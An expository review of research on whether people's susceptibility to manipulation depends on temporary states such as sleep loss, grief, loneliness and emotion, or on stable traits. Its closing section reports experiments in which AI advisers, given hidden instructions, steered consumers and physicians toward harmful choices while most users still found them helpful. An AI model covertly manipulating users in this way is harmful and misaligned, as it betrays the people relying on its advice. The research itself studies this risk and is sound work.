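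In this experiment, the multiplier seems to have depended on the person, unlike in the invented example of the late-night caller, where the situation multiplied everybody's odds by 4. The odds ratio for the interaction was 3.0, which on the usual reading means that each extra impulsive answer tripled the effect of the sleepless night. If losing a night's sleep doubled the odds for a student with one impulsive answer, it would multiply them by 6 for a student with two and by 18 for a student with three. The combined effect of a state and a trait would then be larger than the product of their separate effects. But the interval runs from 1.1 to 8.0, so the true interaction may be tiny, and a test of three puzzles is a poor basis for deciding which suspects need protection.

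The experiment has other limits. Signing had no clear consequences, and a student who couldn't remember every keystroke from a week earlier might have signed to be agreeable. Nobody added a detailed story of how the accident happened, as false confessors often do for the police. The participants were aged 18 to 23 and lost only one night's sleep. They chose their night without knowing whether they would sleep or stay awake, so the assignment was not strictly random, though this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Elizabeth Loftus, one of the researchers, told Smithsonian Magazine that interrogators evidently believe sleep deprivation helps them catch the guilty. Because every participant was innocent, the experiment cannot show whether they are wrong.

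### Leading questions and mediocre advice

A person can sign a false statement without believing it. Mark Blagrove, a psychologist at Swansea University, studied whether tired people also accept false suggestions about what they have heard. He used the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which psychologists more often use to measure lasting differences between people. Participants hear a short story and answer 20 questions, 15 of which suggest something the story doesn't support. In one version, the story mentions that John works in a bank, and participants are asked whether he was a bank director. The tester then usually tells them they made a number of errors and must answer the questions again, to measure how many answers change under pressure.

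Blagrove found in 1996 that sleep-deprived people were more suggestible on this scale than rested people, according to a later paper he co-wrote, *Sleep does not cause false memories on a story-based test of suggestibility* (van Rijn, Carter and colleagues, 2017). One possible reason was that tired people lose confidence in their answers and defer to the questioner. Blagrove and Akehurst tested this in *Effects of sleep loss on confidence-accuracy relationships for reasoning and eyewitness memory* (2000), with 48 people who had gone without sleep for 29 to 50 hours and 45 controls. The sleep-deprived group was again more suggestible, but just as confident as the controls. On tests of logical reasoning, the sleep-deprived group underestimated how well they had done. Tired people may therefore be cautious about their reasoning but still not notice when leading questions influence what they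 remember.

Part of the effect may be forgetting. In an earlier study, *Interrogative suggestibility*, Blagrove, Cole-Morgan and Lambe (1994) found that sleep-deprived people remembered the story less well, and people who have lost track of a story more readily accept suggestions about it. They also found that suggestible people tended to have trouble picking out a simple shape hidden in a complicated figure, so scores on the scale are linked to how a person usually perceives things as well as to sleep loss.

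Two days without sleep is extreme, and most people who meet a recruiter or a swindler have slept a little. Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, tested milder sleep loss. They kept healthy young adults awake for a night and, in another part of the study, limited young adults and teenagers to five hours in bed for seven nights. In both cases, the sleep-deprived participants worked misleading details into their memories of an event more often than well-rested participants did. An ordinary day awake doesn't seem to have this effect. Van Rijn and colleagues tested 94 volunteers after twelve hours that were either spent awake or included a night's sleep, and the two groups accepted false suggestions about equally often.

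Tired people also rely more on advice. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016) asked 96 students to estimate the distances between European cities, then let them revise each estimate after seeing one from an adviser who had supposedly ranked either 7th or 52nd out of 100 at the task. On average, students who had been awake for 24 hours moved 43% of the way from their first estimate to the adviser's, while rested students moved 34%.

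| Adviser's supposed rank | Rested students moved | Sleepless students moved |
|---|---|---|
| 7th of 100 | 47% | 53% |
| 52nd of 100 | 22% | 34% |

The gap was statistically significant only for the mediocre adviser, whose estimates were wrong by 55% on average. The students' own first guesses were wrong by about 46% when rested and 52% when sleepless, so this adviser was worse than they were. Giving his estimates some weight was still reasonable, because two people's guesses often err in opposite directions, and averaging them helps even if the second person is no expert. The students' estimates did improve a little after they heard from him. The experiment therefore shows that tired people give more weight to others' advice, which can help them if the adviser is honest but also makes them easier for a dishonest one to mislead.

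### Tired people do not simply give in

Krizan, Miller and Meissner (2021) found in *Sleep and interrogation* that tired people did not give away more about themselves, which suggests that sleep loss does not wear down resistance in general. They randomly assigned 143 people from a university town to sleep normally or to go to bed two hours later and get up two hours earlier for two nights. The participants then ticked which of 20 offences they had committed, from transporting fireworks to drink-driving, and described the most serious one to an interviewer. Both groups admitted similar offences, but the tired participants gave less detail and tended to report less motivation to remember.

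These results fit the earlier ones if tired people mainly avoid effort. Typing one's name is easier than arguing with the staff, and accepting an adviser's figure is easier than defending one's own, while telling a full story takes effort. The shopping task in *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue* gives this explanation weak support. Participants who had lost sleep were less likely to buy an ugly refrigerator that had a favourable review, and they skipped instructions, but how tired they felt did not predict either. On this view, exhaustion helps a manipulator who needs only agreement or a signature, but it may hinder one who needs the target to study a doctrine or raise money.

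Time of day may also matter. Scherr, Miller and Kassin (2014), in *Midnight Confessions*, questioned 60 people about their past misdeeds in the morning or evening. Evening types admitted to about 13.7 misdeeds in the morning and 9.4 in the evening, according to Criminal Legal News' *Chronotype mismatch as an emerging vulnerability factor in custodial confessions*. Morning types showed a weaker reverse pattern that chance could explain. The researchers didn't know what the participants had done, so those who admitted more may have been more honest rather than more pliable.

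Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Krizan and colleagues mention an analysis of 600 Palestinian former detainees in which those who reported serious sleep deprivation had made more confessions, true or false. But interrogators who keep a prisoner awake are likely to use other harsh methods too.

Krizan and Curran called the experimental evidence on false confessions "preliminary" in 2024. In a later review with the legal scholar Richard Leo, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Exhaustion Loophole*, they still found "only limited evidence" on how sleep disruption affects legal statements, but they proposed three levels of impairment for courts to use. The lowest begins at 24 hours awake, or two nights of four hours' sleep, and they say it puts suspects at higher risk of false confession under accusatory questioning. Krizan's own experiment imposed roughly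 two nights of four hours' sleep and found no increase in admissions, but the interviewer accused nobody. Both the proposed threshold and the experimental result may be right if mild sleep loss matters mainly when someone is pressing for a particular answer.

Louis Jolyon West's claim that cults weaken their followers by keeping them short of sleep therefore has some experimental support, but only for small acts of agreement. A guest who has slept badly may well agree to stay another day, but no experiment described here comes close to showing that she would adopt a new religion.

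### Grief and other bad news

Andre Gould defrauded people who had lost their pets. He told them he had found the animal and would fly it home if they wired money for a carrier, and he used mapping software to describe landmarks near their houses. One victim, who sent $85, said in CNN Money's *DON'T make decisions after suffering a loss* that she had been frantic. Gould took about $20,000 before a court convicted him. He could choose people by their recent loss, which made them temporarily desperate enough to believe him, rather than by how gullible they usually were.

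For the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006), a team led by the psychologist Anthony Pratkanis surveyed 165 people who had lost at least $1,000 to investment or lottery fraud, and 150 randomly chosen people who had not. Victims of both kinds of fraud reported more negative events in their lives, such as illness or financial trouble, than the non-victims did. The team had confirmed every victim's loss, which was important because only 20% to 60% of the victims admitted being defrauded, depending on how the interviewer asked. But the victims came from lists that were not random samples.

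AARP, an American organisation for older people, has run larger surveys. Paulas reports in *What Makes People Fall for Online Fraud?* that it telephoned 11,741 adults in 2014. According to Today, victims of online fraud reported 53% more negative life events than other people, felt more isolated and were twice as likely to have lost a job. *A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022) presents another national survey, which AARP commissioned in late 2020. Interviewers questioned 3,280 adults from a panel designed to represent the American population, and 1,085 of them had lost money to at least one of 26 scams. The interviewers described the scams as "scenarios that are seen in the marketplace", so that people who did not think of themselves as victims could still report a loss.

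Gila Valley Central's *Study: Stress Makes Seniors More Vulnerable to Scam Artists* reports that victims in this survey had experienced more than twice as many stressful events as other people. Public News Service (2021) reported instead that people under stress were twice as likely to lose money. The first claim does not imply the second, and a figure of the second kind is needed to know how much a bereavement or a lay-off raises the risk.

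In all three surveys, fraud victims had been through more trouble than the comparison group, but this doesn't establish that the trouble weakened their resistance. Victims in the 2020 survey had also encountered more scams, so stressed people may just meet more swindlers, perhaps because they spend more time at home by the telephone. A lasting trait, such as a taste for risk, might lead to both money troubles and being defrauded. The first survey also counted events over the previous three to five years, according to CNN Money, and a person who lost a job four years ago may not be in an unusual state today.

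Doug Shadel of AARP, who worked on all three surveys, concluded from them that what matters isn't necessarily who you are but "how you are when the pitch is made". In Aging King County's *Research reveals when and how people become susceptible to fraud* (2021), where he made this point, he also said that studies had found no common trait among victims. The 2006 study only partly supports him. It found no single type of victim. Investment victims were more often male, married and well educated, and they scored higher on a test of financial knowledge. Lottery victims were older and more often lived alone. But both groups were more willing than other people to listen to sales pitches from strangers, and that willingness may well be a lasting habit.

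Grief may make people easier to manipulate, but there is little direct evidence that it does. The surveys' main results combine deaths in the family with redundancy, illness, divorce and debt, so they cannot show the effect of bereavement by itself. Lottery victims were less likely than other people to be married, but a widow may also be older and more alone than her married neighbour, and her husband may have died fifteen years ago. Much of the rest is anecdote or clinical impression, such as Singer's description of recruits as lonely and between attachments. AARP's explanation, that coping with a stressful event uses up mental capacity, is plausible, but the surveys did not measure mental capacity.

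Swindlers act as if a target's circumstances matter. Pratkanis's team also analysed 128 recorded sales pitches made to investigators whom the callers took for elderly customers. The callers used an average of 8.6 tactics per pitch and often began by asking about the person's life. They might play on a widow's sense of having missed out, or offer a self-reliant businessman a chance to use his expertise, which can work even when he isn't in a bad state.

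### Being alone and being left out

Loneliness is easier to study experimentally than grief because researchers can produce a mild version of it in a few minutes. In a common method, a volunteer plays an online ball-tossing game with two other players, who soon stop throwing her the ball. Carter-Sowell, Chen and Williams reported in *Ostracism Increases Social Susceptibility* (2008) that people who had just been excluded complied more readily with requests. Hales and Williams, in *Marginalized Individuals and Extremism* (2018), found that exclusion also made people more open to extreme groups, which bears more directly on cults than the sleep experiments do. But being interested in a group is not the same as joining it, and a snub from strangers in a game is quite different from six months without friends in a new city.

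Surveys cover longer periods. The FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the American securities industry's regulator, found that socially isolated people who encountered a scam were more likely to lose money. The victims AARP surveyed also reported less support from family and friends. As with the widowed teacher, the cause could be that they had no one to object, rather than that their judgement was impaired.

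In *Is Psychological Vulnerability Related to the Experience of Fraud in Older Adults?* (2013), the psychologist Peter Lichtenberg and his colleagues used a national survey that had measured depression and social needs in 4,440 older Americans years before asking them about fraud. Overall, 4.5% reported fraud in the previous five years. The rate was 14% among the small group with the most symptoms of depression and the least satisfied social needs, and 4.1% among everyone else. Unmet social needs did not predict fraud independently, so the combination seems to matter more than loneliness alone.

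The depression came first, so distress over the fraud cannot explain this result. But a low mood that predicts fraud several years later looks more like a lasting condition than a temporary state. Some of these people may have been depressed for most of their lives. The result supports the idea that depressed and lonely people are at higher risk, but it doesn't show that the risk falls when they recover.

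Living with other people does not guarantee protection either. The investment victims in Pratkanis's survey were less likely than non-victims to live alone, but more likely to say they relied on their own experience and knowledge in financial matters. A married man who never mentions his investments to his wife is still isolated when a swindler offers him one.

### Excitement, fear and anger

Victims in AARP's 2020 survey remembered stronger emotions during the encounter than non-victims did, and more of them remembered feeling out of control (AARP, 2021). This is weak evidence because the victims were recalling the encounter after they had lost money, and their emotion may have been a result of believing the story. Someone who thinks she has won a lottery will be more excited than someone who has recognised the trick.

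In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (2018), Katharina Kircanski and colleagues randomly assigned younger adults (aged 30 to 40) and older adults (aged 65 to 85) to tasks that aroused strong pleasant feelings, strong unpleasant feelings or little feeling, then showed them misleading advertisements. Both kinds of arousal increased people's stated intention to buy, by similar amounts in the two age groups. Older adults were keener to buy than younger adults whichever task they had done, so there was a lasting difference between the age groups as well as a temporary effect of emotion.

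The effect appeared clearly only among people in whom the task had produced the intended feeling. That is reasonable, since an emotion is unlikely to influence someone who doesn't feel it. But relying on this subgroup loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because people whose emotions are easily aroused may also be easier to persuade to buy. The participants also only said what they would buy, without spending their own money.

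Different emotions can have opposite effects, so describing a target as "emotional" or "stressed" is too vague to predict what she will do. Häusser and colleagues cite experiments in which anxious people and grateful people took more advice, while angry people took less. The anxious people took more because they had come to think less of themselves. A recruiter might therefore gain influence by frightening a guest and then comforting her, as the interrogators of Lifton's prisoners did, but lose it by merely annoying her.

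### Does willpower run out?

Much popular writing explains all these effects by what psychologists call ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply and that people give in once a hard day has used it up. If this were true, almost any demanding experience would leave people easier to manipulate, and there would be little need to study sleep loss, grief and loneliness separately.

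Two large studies, each run across many laboratories, found little support for the idea. Martin Hagger and colleagues coordinated the first in 2016, with 23 laboratories and about 2,100 participants, and Kathleen Vohs and colleagues coordinated the second in 2021, with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants. In both, people who had just done a task requiring self-control performed almost the same on the next task as people who had not. A small effect might still exist, or the tasks may have been too short to tire anyone. But the effect is clearly not as large or dependable as many earlier studies had reported.

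Some confession researchers still work from the theory that willpower can be used up. In *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues (2025) interviewed 486 students about offences such as vandalism and assault. In the simulated interrogation condition, every denial brought 32 tedious follow-up questions, while students were told that frequent admissions would mean meeting a police officer. Some students first attempted unsolvable anagrams, which was expected to use up their willpower and make them admit more. They did not admit significantly more than students who did the anagrams afterwards. Heemskerk and colleagues suspect that the anagrams were too weak to have the expected effect.

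The interview itself did have an effect. In the combined results of this experiment and a smaller one, students gave up on the anagrams after about 8.5 minutes if they had been through the imitation interrogation, and after about 10.9 minutes if they had answered the questions without pressure. Heemskerk and colleagues interpret this as a loss of self-control. It could equally be irritation, since students who had just spent half an hour fending off pointless questions had little reason to persist with a puzzle that was also pointless.

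The willpower theory has failed, but the results it was supposed to explain still stand. Frenda and colleagues counted signatures, and their count is valid whatever made the tired students sign. Häusser and colleagues based their prediction partly on the argument that sleep loss weakens self-control, and the prediction came true, though perhaps for another reason. But nobody can now assume that a state lowers resistance just because it is tiring or unpleasant, so each state needs its own evidence.

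On that basis, sleep loss ranks first. Several research groups have deprived people of sleep and found that they yielded more on different measures, though the samples were small and little was at stake. Strong emotion ranks second because it has changed what people intend to buy and how much advice they take in experiments, but the direction depends on the emotion. Isolation is third. Brief exclusion has effects in the laboratory, and Lichtenberg's figures show a higher risk outside it, but the two kinds of study measure very different things. Grief is fourth, for lack of studies that separate it from other misfortunes, and ordinary mental effort is last because the large tests found almost no effect.

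This order partly reflects what an ethics committee will allow. Grief could be more dangerous than a sleepless night, since it lasts for months and often brings bad sleep, loneliness and fear. The retired teacher who sent away her savings had all of these at once when the caller rang. Experiments that change one thing at a time cannot show whether the effects of such states add up or make each other worse, as those of sleep loss and impulsive thinking did in Frenda's students.

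## How stable and how large the differences between people are

In Frenda's study, 14 of the 44 students who had gone a night without sleep refused twice to sign the false statement, while 8 of the rested students signed it at the first request. Luck or a passing mood may explain some of these differences. But if susceptibility is a trait, most of the students who refused would refuse again a year later, and a test given beforehand should help predict who would refuse.

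### Leading questions and false confessions

The best-known test is the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, the story with leading questions that Blagrove gave to his tired volunteers. It produces two scores: yield, the number of leading questions a person goes along with at first (at most 15), and shift, the number of answers the person changes after the tester criticizes them (at most 20). Someone who remembers the story well but hates criticism might score 2 on yield and 12 on shift. Gisli Gudjonsson, the forensic psychologist who designed the scale, also wrote a questionnaire on compliance, which means going along with people despite knowing better.

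*The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions* (Otgaar, Schell-Leugers and colleagues, 2021) combined experiments much like Frenda's, in which a researcher falsely accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. Students who signed a confession scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on suggestibility than students who refused. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen signer would outscore a randomly chosen refuser about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The difference in compliance was smaller and could be due to chance.

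In studies of suspects and prisoners, alleged false confessors scored 1.09 standard deviations higher on suggestibility than the people they were compared with, which means an alleged false confessor would score higher than a comparison subject about 78% of the time. Much of this large difference depends on the comparison group. In one study, 12 alleged false confessors averaged 10.5 on the suggestibility scale, and 8 suspects who had denied everything averaged 3. People who hold out against the police are unusually resistant, so comparing them with alleged false confessors exaggerates how well the scale would sort ordinary suspects. Among Icelandic prisoners, the 58 who said they had once confessed falsely averaged 9.0, slightly below the 9.4 average of the 213 who said they had not.

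Nobody knows how many of these confessions were false. Some of the evidence may also be circular. Gudjonsson reviewed 34 British convictions that courts had overturned because of false confessions, and suggestibility and compliance were the weaknesses that mattered most to the appeals. If a high score for suggestibility or compliance helps persuade a court that a confession was false, confessions known to be false will tend to come from high scorers.

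The laboratory figure may be too low. University students score lower than real suspects on average, and a trait predicts less when the people in a study differ little on it. The pressure can also be too strong for differences to show. In Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel's original 1996 experiment, 69% of students signed the confession overall, but all of them did when they had been typing fast and a witness lied about seeing them press the key. The true relation probably lies between the two estimates, and the laboratory one is more trustworthy because the researchers knew that everybody was innocent.

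### Twenty-five years of hypnosis

The strongest evidence that any kind of suggestibility lasts comes from hypnosis. Between 1958 and 1962, psychologists at Stanford hypnotised students, gave them 12 suggestions, such as that an outstretched arm was growing heavy, and scored each student by how many they responded to. Carlo Piccione, Ernest Hilgard and Philip Zimbardo traced 50 of these people, who had also taken the test in 1970, and tested them again in 1985 for *On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period* (1989).

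| Interval | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| Student years to 1970 (about 10 years) | .64 |
| 1970 to 1985 (15 years) | .82 |
| Student years to 1985 (about 25 years) | .71 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position, and 0 would mean that the first score did not predict the second. At .71, about three in four of those in the top half as students would still be there in middle age. The typical person's score changed by one point. Over those 25 years many of them presumably married, lost parents, and changed jobs, but their responses to a hypnotist changed little.

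Zimbardo, who later made the "you or I" claim about cults, helped produce some of the best evidence for a stable trait. The two views are compatible, because a strong situation can make everyone more susceptible without changing how people rank relative to one another.

Fifty people is a small sample, and Spanos et al. (1994), in *Long-term and short-term stability of behavioral and subjective indexes of hypnotizability*, found only moderate stability in one of the two groups they retested with a different scale. A bigger problem is that the test measures something closer to a talent for absorption than to being fooled. A person who lets an arm sink at a hypnotist's suggestion has already agreed to cooperate. Gudjonsson regards giving in to a questioner as a separate kind of suggestibility, with little relation to the hypnotic kind.

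### People who are defrauded twice

Fraud ought to offer more direct evidence, because some victims lose money repeatedly. Suppose that 5% of people lose money to fraud each year. If everyone ran the same risk, 5% of last year's victims would lose money again this year. If instead a tenth of the population ran a 32% risk every year and everyone else a 2% risk, the overall rate would still be 5%, but about 21% of last year's victims would lose money again. A stable trait would therefore produce a high rate of repeat victimisation.

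Factors other than a stable trait would also make past victims more likely to be defrauded again. Swindlers sell one another lists of people who have paid before, so last year's victims get more calls. Some callers specialise in offering to recover lost money, which tempts past victims much more than other people. The circumstances that made a person vulnerable, such as debt or living alone, may also persist a year later. To find out how much a trait contributes, a researcher would have to count calls as well as losses and see whether past victims yield to a larger share of similar approaches than other people do.

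### Looking for a persuadable kind of person

Even if each of these tendencies is stable, they may not form a single trait. A man who gives way to a stern questioner might be hard to sway with flattery. Otgaar and colleagues mention research in which no trait was strongly related to how readily people form false memories, although suggestible people would be expected to form them more readily.

Psychologists have looked for a general trait of susceptibility to persuasion since the 1950s. In 1992 Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood combined studies that had measured people's self-esteem or intelligence and how far they changed their minds. More intelligent people were somewhat harder to influence, and people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem. Rhodes and Wood explained the self-esteem finding by arguing that a person must take in a message and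 then accept it. People with very low self-esteem are often too withdrawn or distracted to take the message in, while people with high self-esteem take it in but trust their own opinion.

This complicates the popular idea that manipulators look for people with the lowest self-esteem. But it may apply less to simple approaches. Very low self-esteem might protect someone from a complicated argument for a new religion, which requires attention, but not from a compliment, which requires hardly any.

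In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) goes further in arguing against the idea that some types of people are easier to persuade. He draws on many randomised experiments in which some people received an argument or facts about a policy and others did not. Almost every group moved in the direction of the argument, and by similar amounts, whether he divided people by party, age, education, race or sex. The movement was usually small, around five percentage points, and shrank to between a third and a half of its original size within ten days.

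In one experiment, people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul arguing for a flat tax, then rated the idea on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people recruited online, Republicans moved 1.13 points towards it and Democrats 0.54. Among policy professionals, Republicans moved 0.52 points and Democrats 0.29. Coppock describes these effects as qualitatively similar. They were only loosely parallel, since Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, but both parties moved in the same direction, even among the professionals.

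In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. The effects were small regardless of who was watching.

If the persuadable minority were mostly, say, older people with little education, that group would shift much further than the others. It doesn't, which is good evidence against the usual stereotypes. It is weaker evidence against a persuadable minority that survey questions don't identify. An average shift of five points could mean that everyone became slightly more favourable, or that one person in twenty changed sides and nobody else moved. If those people were spread evenly across parties and age groups, every group would still shift by five points. An experiment that tests each person only once cannot distinguish these possibilities.

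Coppock's result may also not extend to manipulation. He limits it to facts and arguments, which give people something to weigh, and excludes messages about which groups support what, because these can push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. Manipulation mostly falls outside these limits. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five political scientists discuss his book and raise further limits. Jamie Druckman notes that communicators increasingly target their messages, and that effects could vary with the context and the dose even if people are much alike. John Sides observes that survey experiments force people to read things they might never have chosen.

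A cult recruiter or a swindler can change the pitch for each target, keep going for weeks and give up on anyone who seems doubtful, which would bring out differences between people that a single newspaper article does not. If a message moves nearly everybody only slightly, the most and least persuadable people can't be very far apart in their response to it, but they might be on a stronger message.

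### How large is a correlation of .30?

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that personality tests predict behaviour poorly. According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, he claimed that a trait seldom correlates with behaviour above .30, or at most .40, and that behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in another no better. A correlation of .30 accounts for only 9% of the variation between people, and many psychologists concluded that the situation must account for most of the rest.

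David Funder and Daniel Ozer checked that conclusion in 1983 by converting the results of some of the most famous experiments on the power of the situation into correlations too. Whether a person helped someone in trouble correlated about .38 with the number of bystanders and about .39 with being in a hurry. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, the correlations with obedience were .42 for the victim's distance and .36 for the authority's. These effects were about as large as the trait correlations that people had dismissed as trivial.

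A correlation of .40 is also larger than it sounds. If half of a group score high on a trait and half yield to a salesman, a correlation of .40 means that 70% of the high scorers yield, compared with 30% of the low scorers. In Frenda's experiment, a sleepless night had a correlation of about .34 with signing a false confession at the first request. The suggestibility gap in Otgaar's laboratory studies is equivalent to a correlation of about .16. So on similar tasks, a sleepless night predicted false confession roughly twice as well as a suggestibility score did, though the samples differed and students are a narrow group.

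Most personality psychologists now accept that both traits and situations matter, partly because a trait predicts behaviour over many occasions much better than it predicts a single act. If a person's reactions on any two occasions correlate .30, their averages over two sets of 20 occasions should correlate about .90. A woman's trusting temperament may therefore be very useful for predicting how many callers she will believe over twenty years, though nearly useless for predicting whether she will believe any one of them.

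### Who obeyed and who refused

People usually cite Milgram's experiments, run in 1961 and 1962 with members of the public, as proof that a situation can make anyone do anything. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes, up to 450 volts. Participants didn't know that the learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 25 of 40 people continued to 450 volts.

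Milgram ran 23 versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts.

| What changed | Went to 450 volts | Stopped earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the participant read the questions | 37 of 40 | 3 |
| Two other "teachers" urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 | 11 |
| Best-known version, with the learner shouting from the next room | 25 of 40 | 15 |
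| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 24 |
| Participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 28 |
| Experimenter left the participant to carry on alone | 9 of 40 | 31 |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 | 36 |
| Participant chose the level of shock | 1 of 40 | 39 |

In the version of Milgram's experiment where the learner was the participant's own friend or relative, 3 of 20 participants gave the maximum shock. Across all 21 versions, 323 of 740 people (44%) did. Most people therefore stopped earlier, and Funder, in *Contrary to Belief, Not Everyone Will Blindly Follow Orders*, objects to the common belief that Milgram showed almost anybody would obey.

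But the table also shows how strongly the situation can affect obedience. The difference between the best-known version and the one with two rebels corresponds to a correlation of about .55, well above Funder and Ozer's figures. Two people refusing protected participants better than any personality trait is likely to. Haslam and colleagues found that eight features of the situation independently affected obedience, including how close the learner was and whether the experimenter gave firm orders. Together, the features they coded scored 0.30 on a measure from 0 to 1 that roughly resembles the share of variation explained. The remainder includes personality, but also luck and anything else nobody recorded.

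Some of the variation between versions of Milgram's experiment must be due to luck or small accidents. Two versions differed only in the actors who played the experimenter and the learner, yet obedience fell from 26 of 40 participants to 20. Historians working in Milgram's archive have also found discrepancies between what he published and what his staff did, so the table is less exact than it looks.

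In Milgram's experiment, 15 people stopped and 25 went on, in the same room with the same script. Milgram was sure that personality had something to do with the difference, "but I know we have not found it", as Psychology Rocks' *Begue et al (2014)* quotes him. His most obedient participants did score higher on a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes. Laurent Bègue and his colleagues later telephoned about 65 people who had taken part in a French version staged as a television quiz. The Psychologist reports that the more obedient participants were more agreeable and conscientious, and that people who described themselves as left-wing were more likely to disobey. Women who had taken part in strikes or other protests also disobeyed more.

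Those results are tentative because the sample was small and the researchers measured personality eight months after the quiz, when taking part might have changed how people saw themselves. If the results hold up, the people who gave in to this kind of pressure were considerate and reliable, not weak or foolish, and disliked letting the experimenter down. The same people might be excellent at spotting a fraudulent email, because conscientious people read carefully.

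### Approaching the same people more than once

To find out how much of susceptibility is lasting, researchers would have to try to manipulate the same people several times, in different states, with attempts of similar strength. Differences between people's averages across all the occasions would show the trait, while a rise shared by everyone when short of sleep would show the effect of the state. Some people may also react to lost sleep much more than others, as Frenda's impulsive students seem to have done, but researchers would need several attempts on each person in each state to distinguish such differences from chance.

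In Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview (Part 2)*, the psychologist John Kihlstrom describes a 1961 experiment in which André Weitzenhoffer and Bernard Sjoberg gave people 17 suggestions, both with and without hypnotising them first. The two sets of scores correlated .79, so the people who responded most in one condition mostly responded most in the other. But hypnosis also raised the average score by 0.80 standard deviations, which would move an average person above nearly four-fifths of those who were not hypnotised.

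If the scores were equally spread in both conditions, these two figures imply that about 68% of the variation came from differences between people that showed up both times, about 14% from hypnosis, and the remaining 18% from individual reactions and chance. But these shares depend on how strong the state is. If hypnosis had raised scores by 2 standard deviations instead of 0.80, with everything else the same, it would have accounted for 50% of the variation and the lasting differences for about 40%. How much of susceptibility is a trait therefore depends on which people, states and techniques a study includes.

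Nobody appears to have done the same for fraud, recruitment or flattery. Such a study would be hard to run, since few people would volunteer to have someone try to swindle them every month, and those who did would be on their guard. A milder version looks feasible, because many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails throughout the year to see who clicks. If some of them also agreed to keep a short daily record of their sleep, their mood and who they were with, researchers could compare each person's bad weeks with their good ones.

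## Experiments in which AI systems try to manipulate ordinary people

A chatbot can consistently give hundreds of volunteers the same kind of advice with the same hidden aim, which no team of human recruiters or swindlers could do. Several research groups have randomly assigned people to an honest AI adviser or to one working against them, and compared what people chose.

Coppock's small shifts of opinion could mean that everyone yields a little or that a few people yield a lot. Large effects in such trials can help distinguish the two. Suppose 10% of people choose badly with an honest adviser and 50% with a dishonest one. The dishonest adviser must then have changed the choices of at least 40% of people, so susceptibility isn't limited to a few. But the same 40% might yield every time and the other 60% never, so susceptibility could still be a stable trait.

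### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published one of these experiments in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. They excluded people at particular risk, which left 233 participants. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the participants' decisions as everyday ones, such as which fitness tracker to buy or what to do after a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one clearly the best. The worse options included buying a product that locked the buyer into a subscription and, after the fight, blaming oneself.

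Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again. One group had a neutral adviser. The second group's adviser had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points if the participant ended up preferring a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one. The third group's adviser had the same aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

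The two manipulative advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the bad option by about 5 to 8. The share of people who preferred it rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. By another measure, about 42% of ratings in the emotional decisions moved in a harmful direction with a manipulative adviser, compared with 13% with the neutral one. The Standard reported in *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) that people chose badly "five to eight times more often", which confuses odds with probability, as accounts of the sleep experiment also did.

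Self-esteem and the other traits that Sabour's team measured had small or borderline significant effects. This is weaker evidence against a susceptible personality than it may seem. Only about 155 people talked to a manipulative adviser, and in a sample that small, a true correlation of .16, like the one between suggestibility and false confession in the laboratory, could easily come out anywhere from 0 to .31. The study also excluded people at risk, which probably removed some of the most susceptible. The advisers had each participant's personality profile, too. If an adviser flatters a vain person and reassures an anxious one, both may yield, and personality will appear not to matter even though it determined which approach worked.

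Most participants still called the manipulative advisers helpful (76% to 87%, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral one). Some mentioned, without being asked, that the adviser might have an ulterior motive.

### Doctors and investors

Professional training might protect people from manipulation even if temperament does not. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested 225 physicians from 42 countries on anonymised cases from neurocritical care, a field they all worked in. Each physician used the same AI model under two sets of instructions, without knowing about either. One set directed the model to steer the physician towards correct decisions, and the other towards decisions that a panel of experts considered harmful.

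Harmful decisions rose from 2% with the honest instructions to 49% with the hostile ones, and correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Of the 225 physicians, 190 made at least one harmful decision with the hostile instructions, and 21 did with the honest ones. So at least 169, or three in four, made a harmful decision only when the AI was steering them towards it. Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians, and only two suspected systematic steering.

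The other 35 physicians made no harmful decision even with the hostile instructions. On average, each physician faced five or six decisions on which the AI was trying to mislead them. If all 225 had run the same 49% risk each time, only about six would have made no harmful decision. This suggests that most experts can be misled, but that some are considerably harder to mislead than others. The calculation is rough, however, and decisions on the same patient may depend on one another, so a physician who resisted the first bad suggestion may have had an easier time with the rest.

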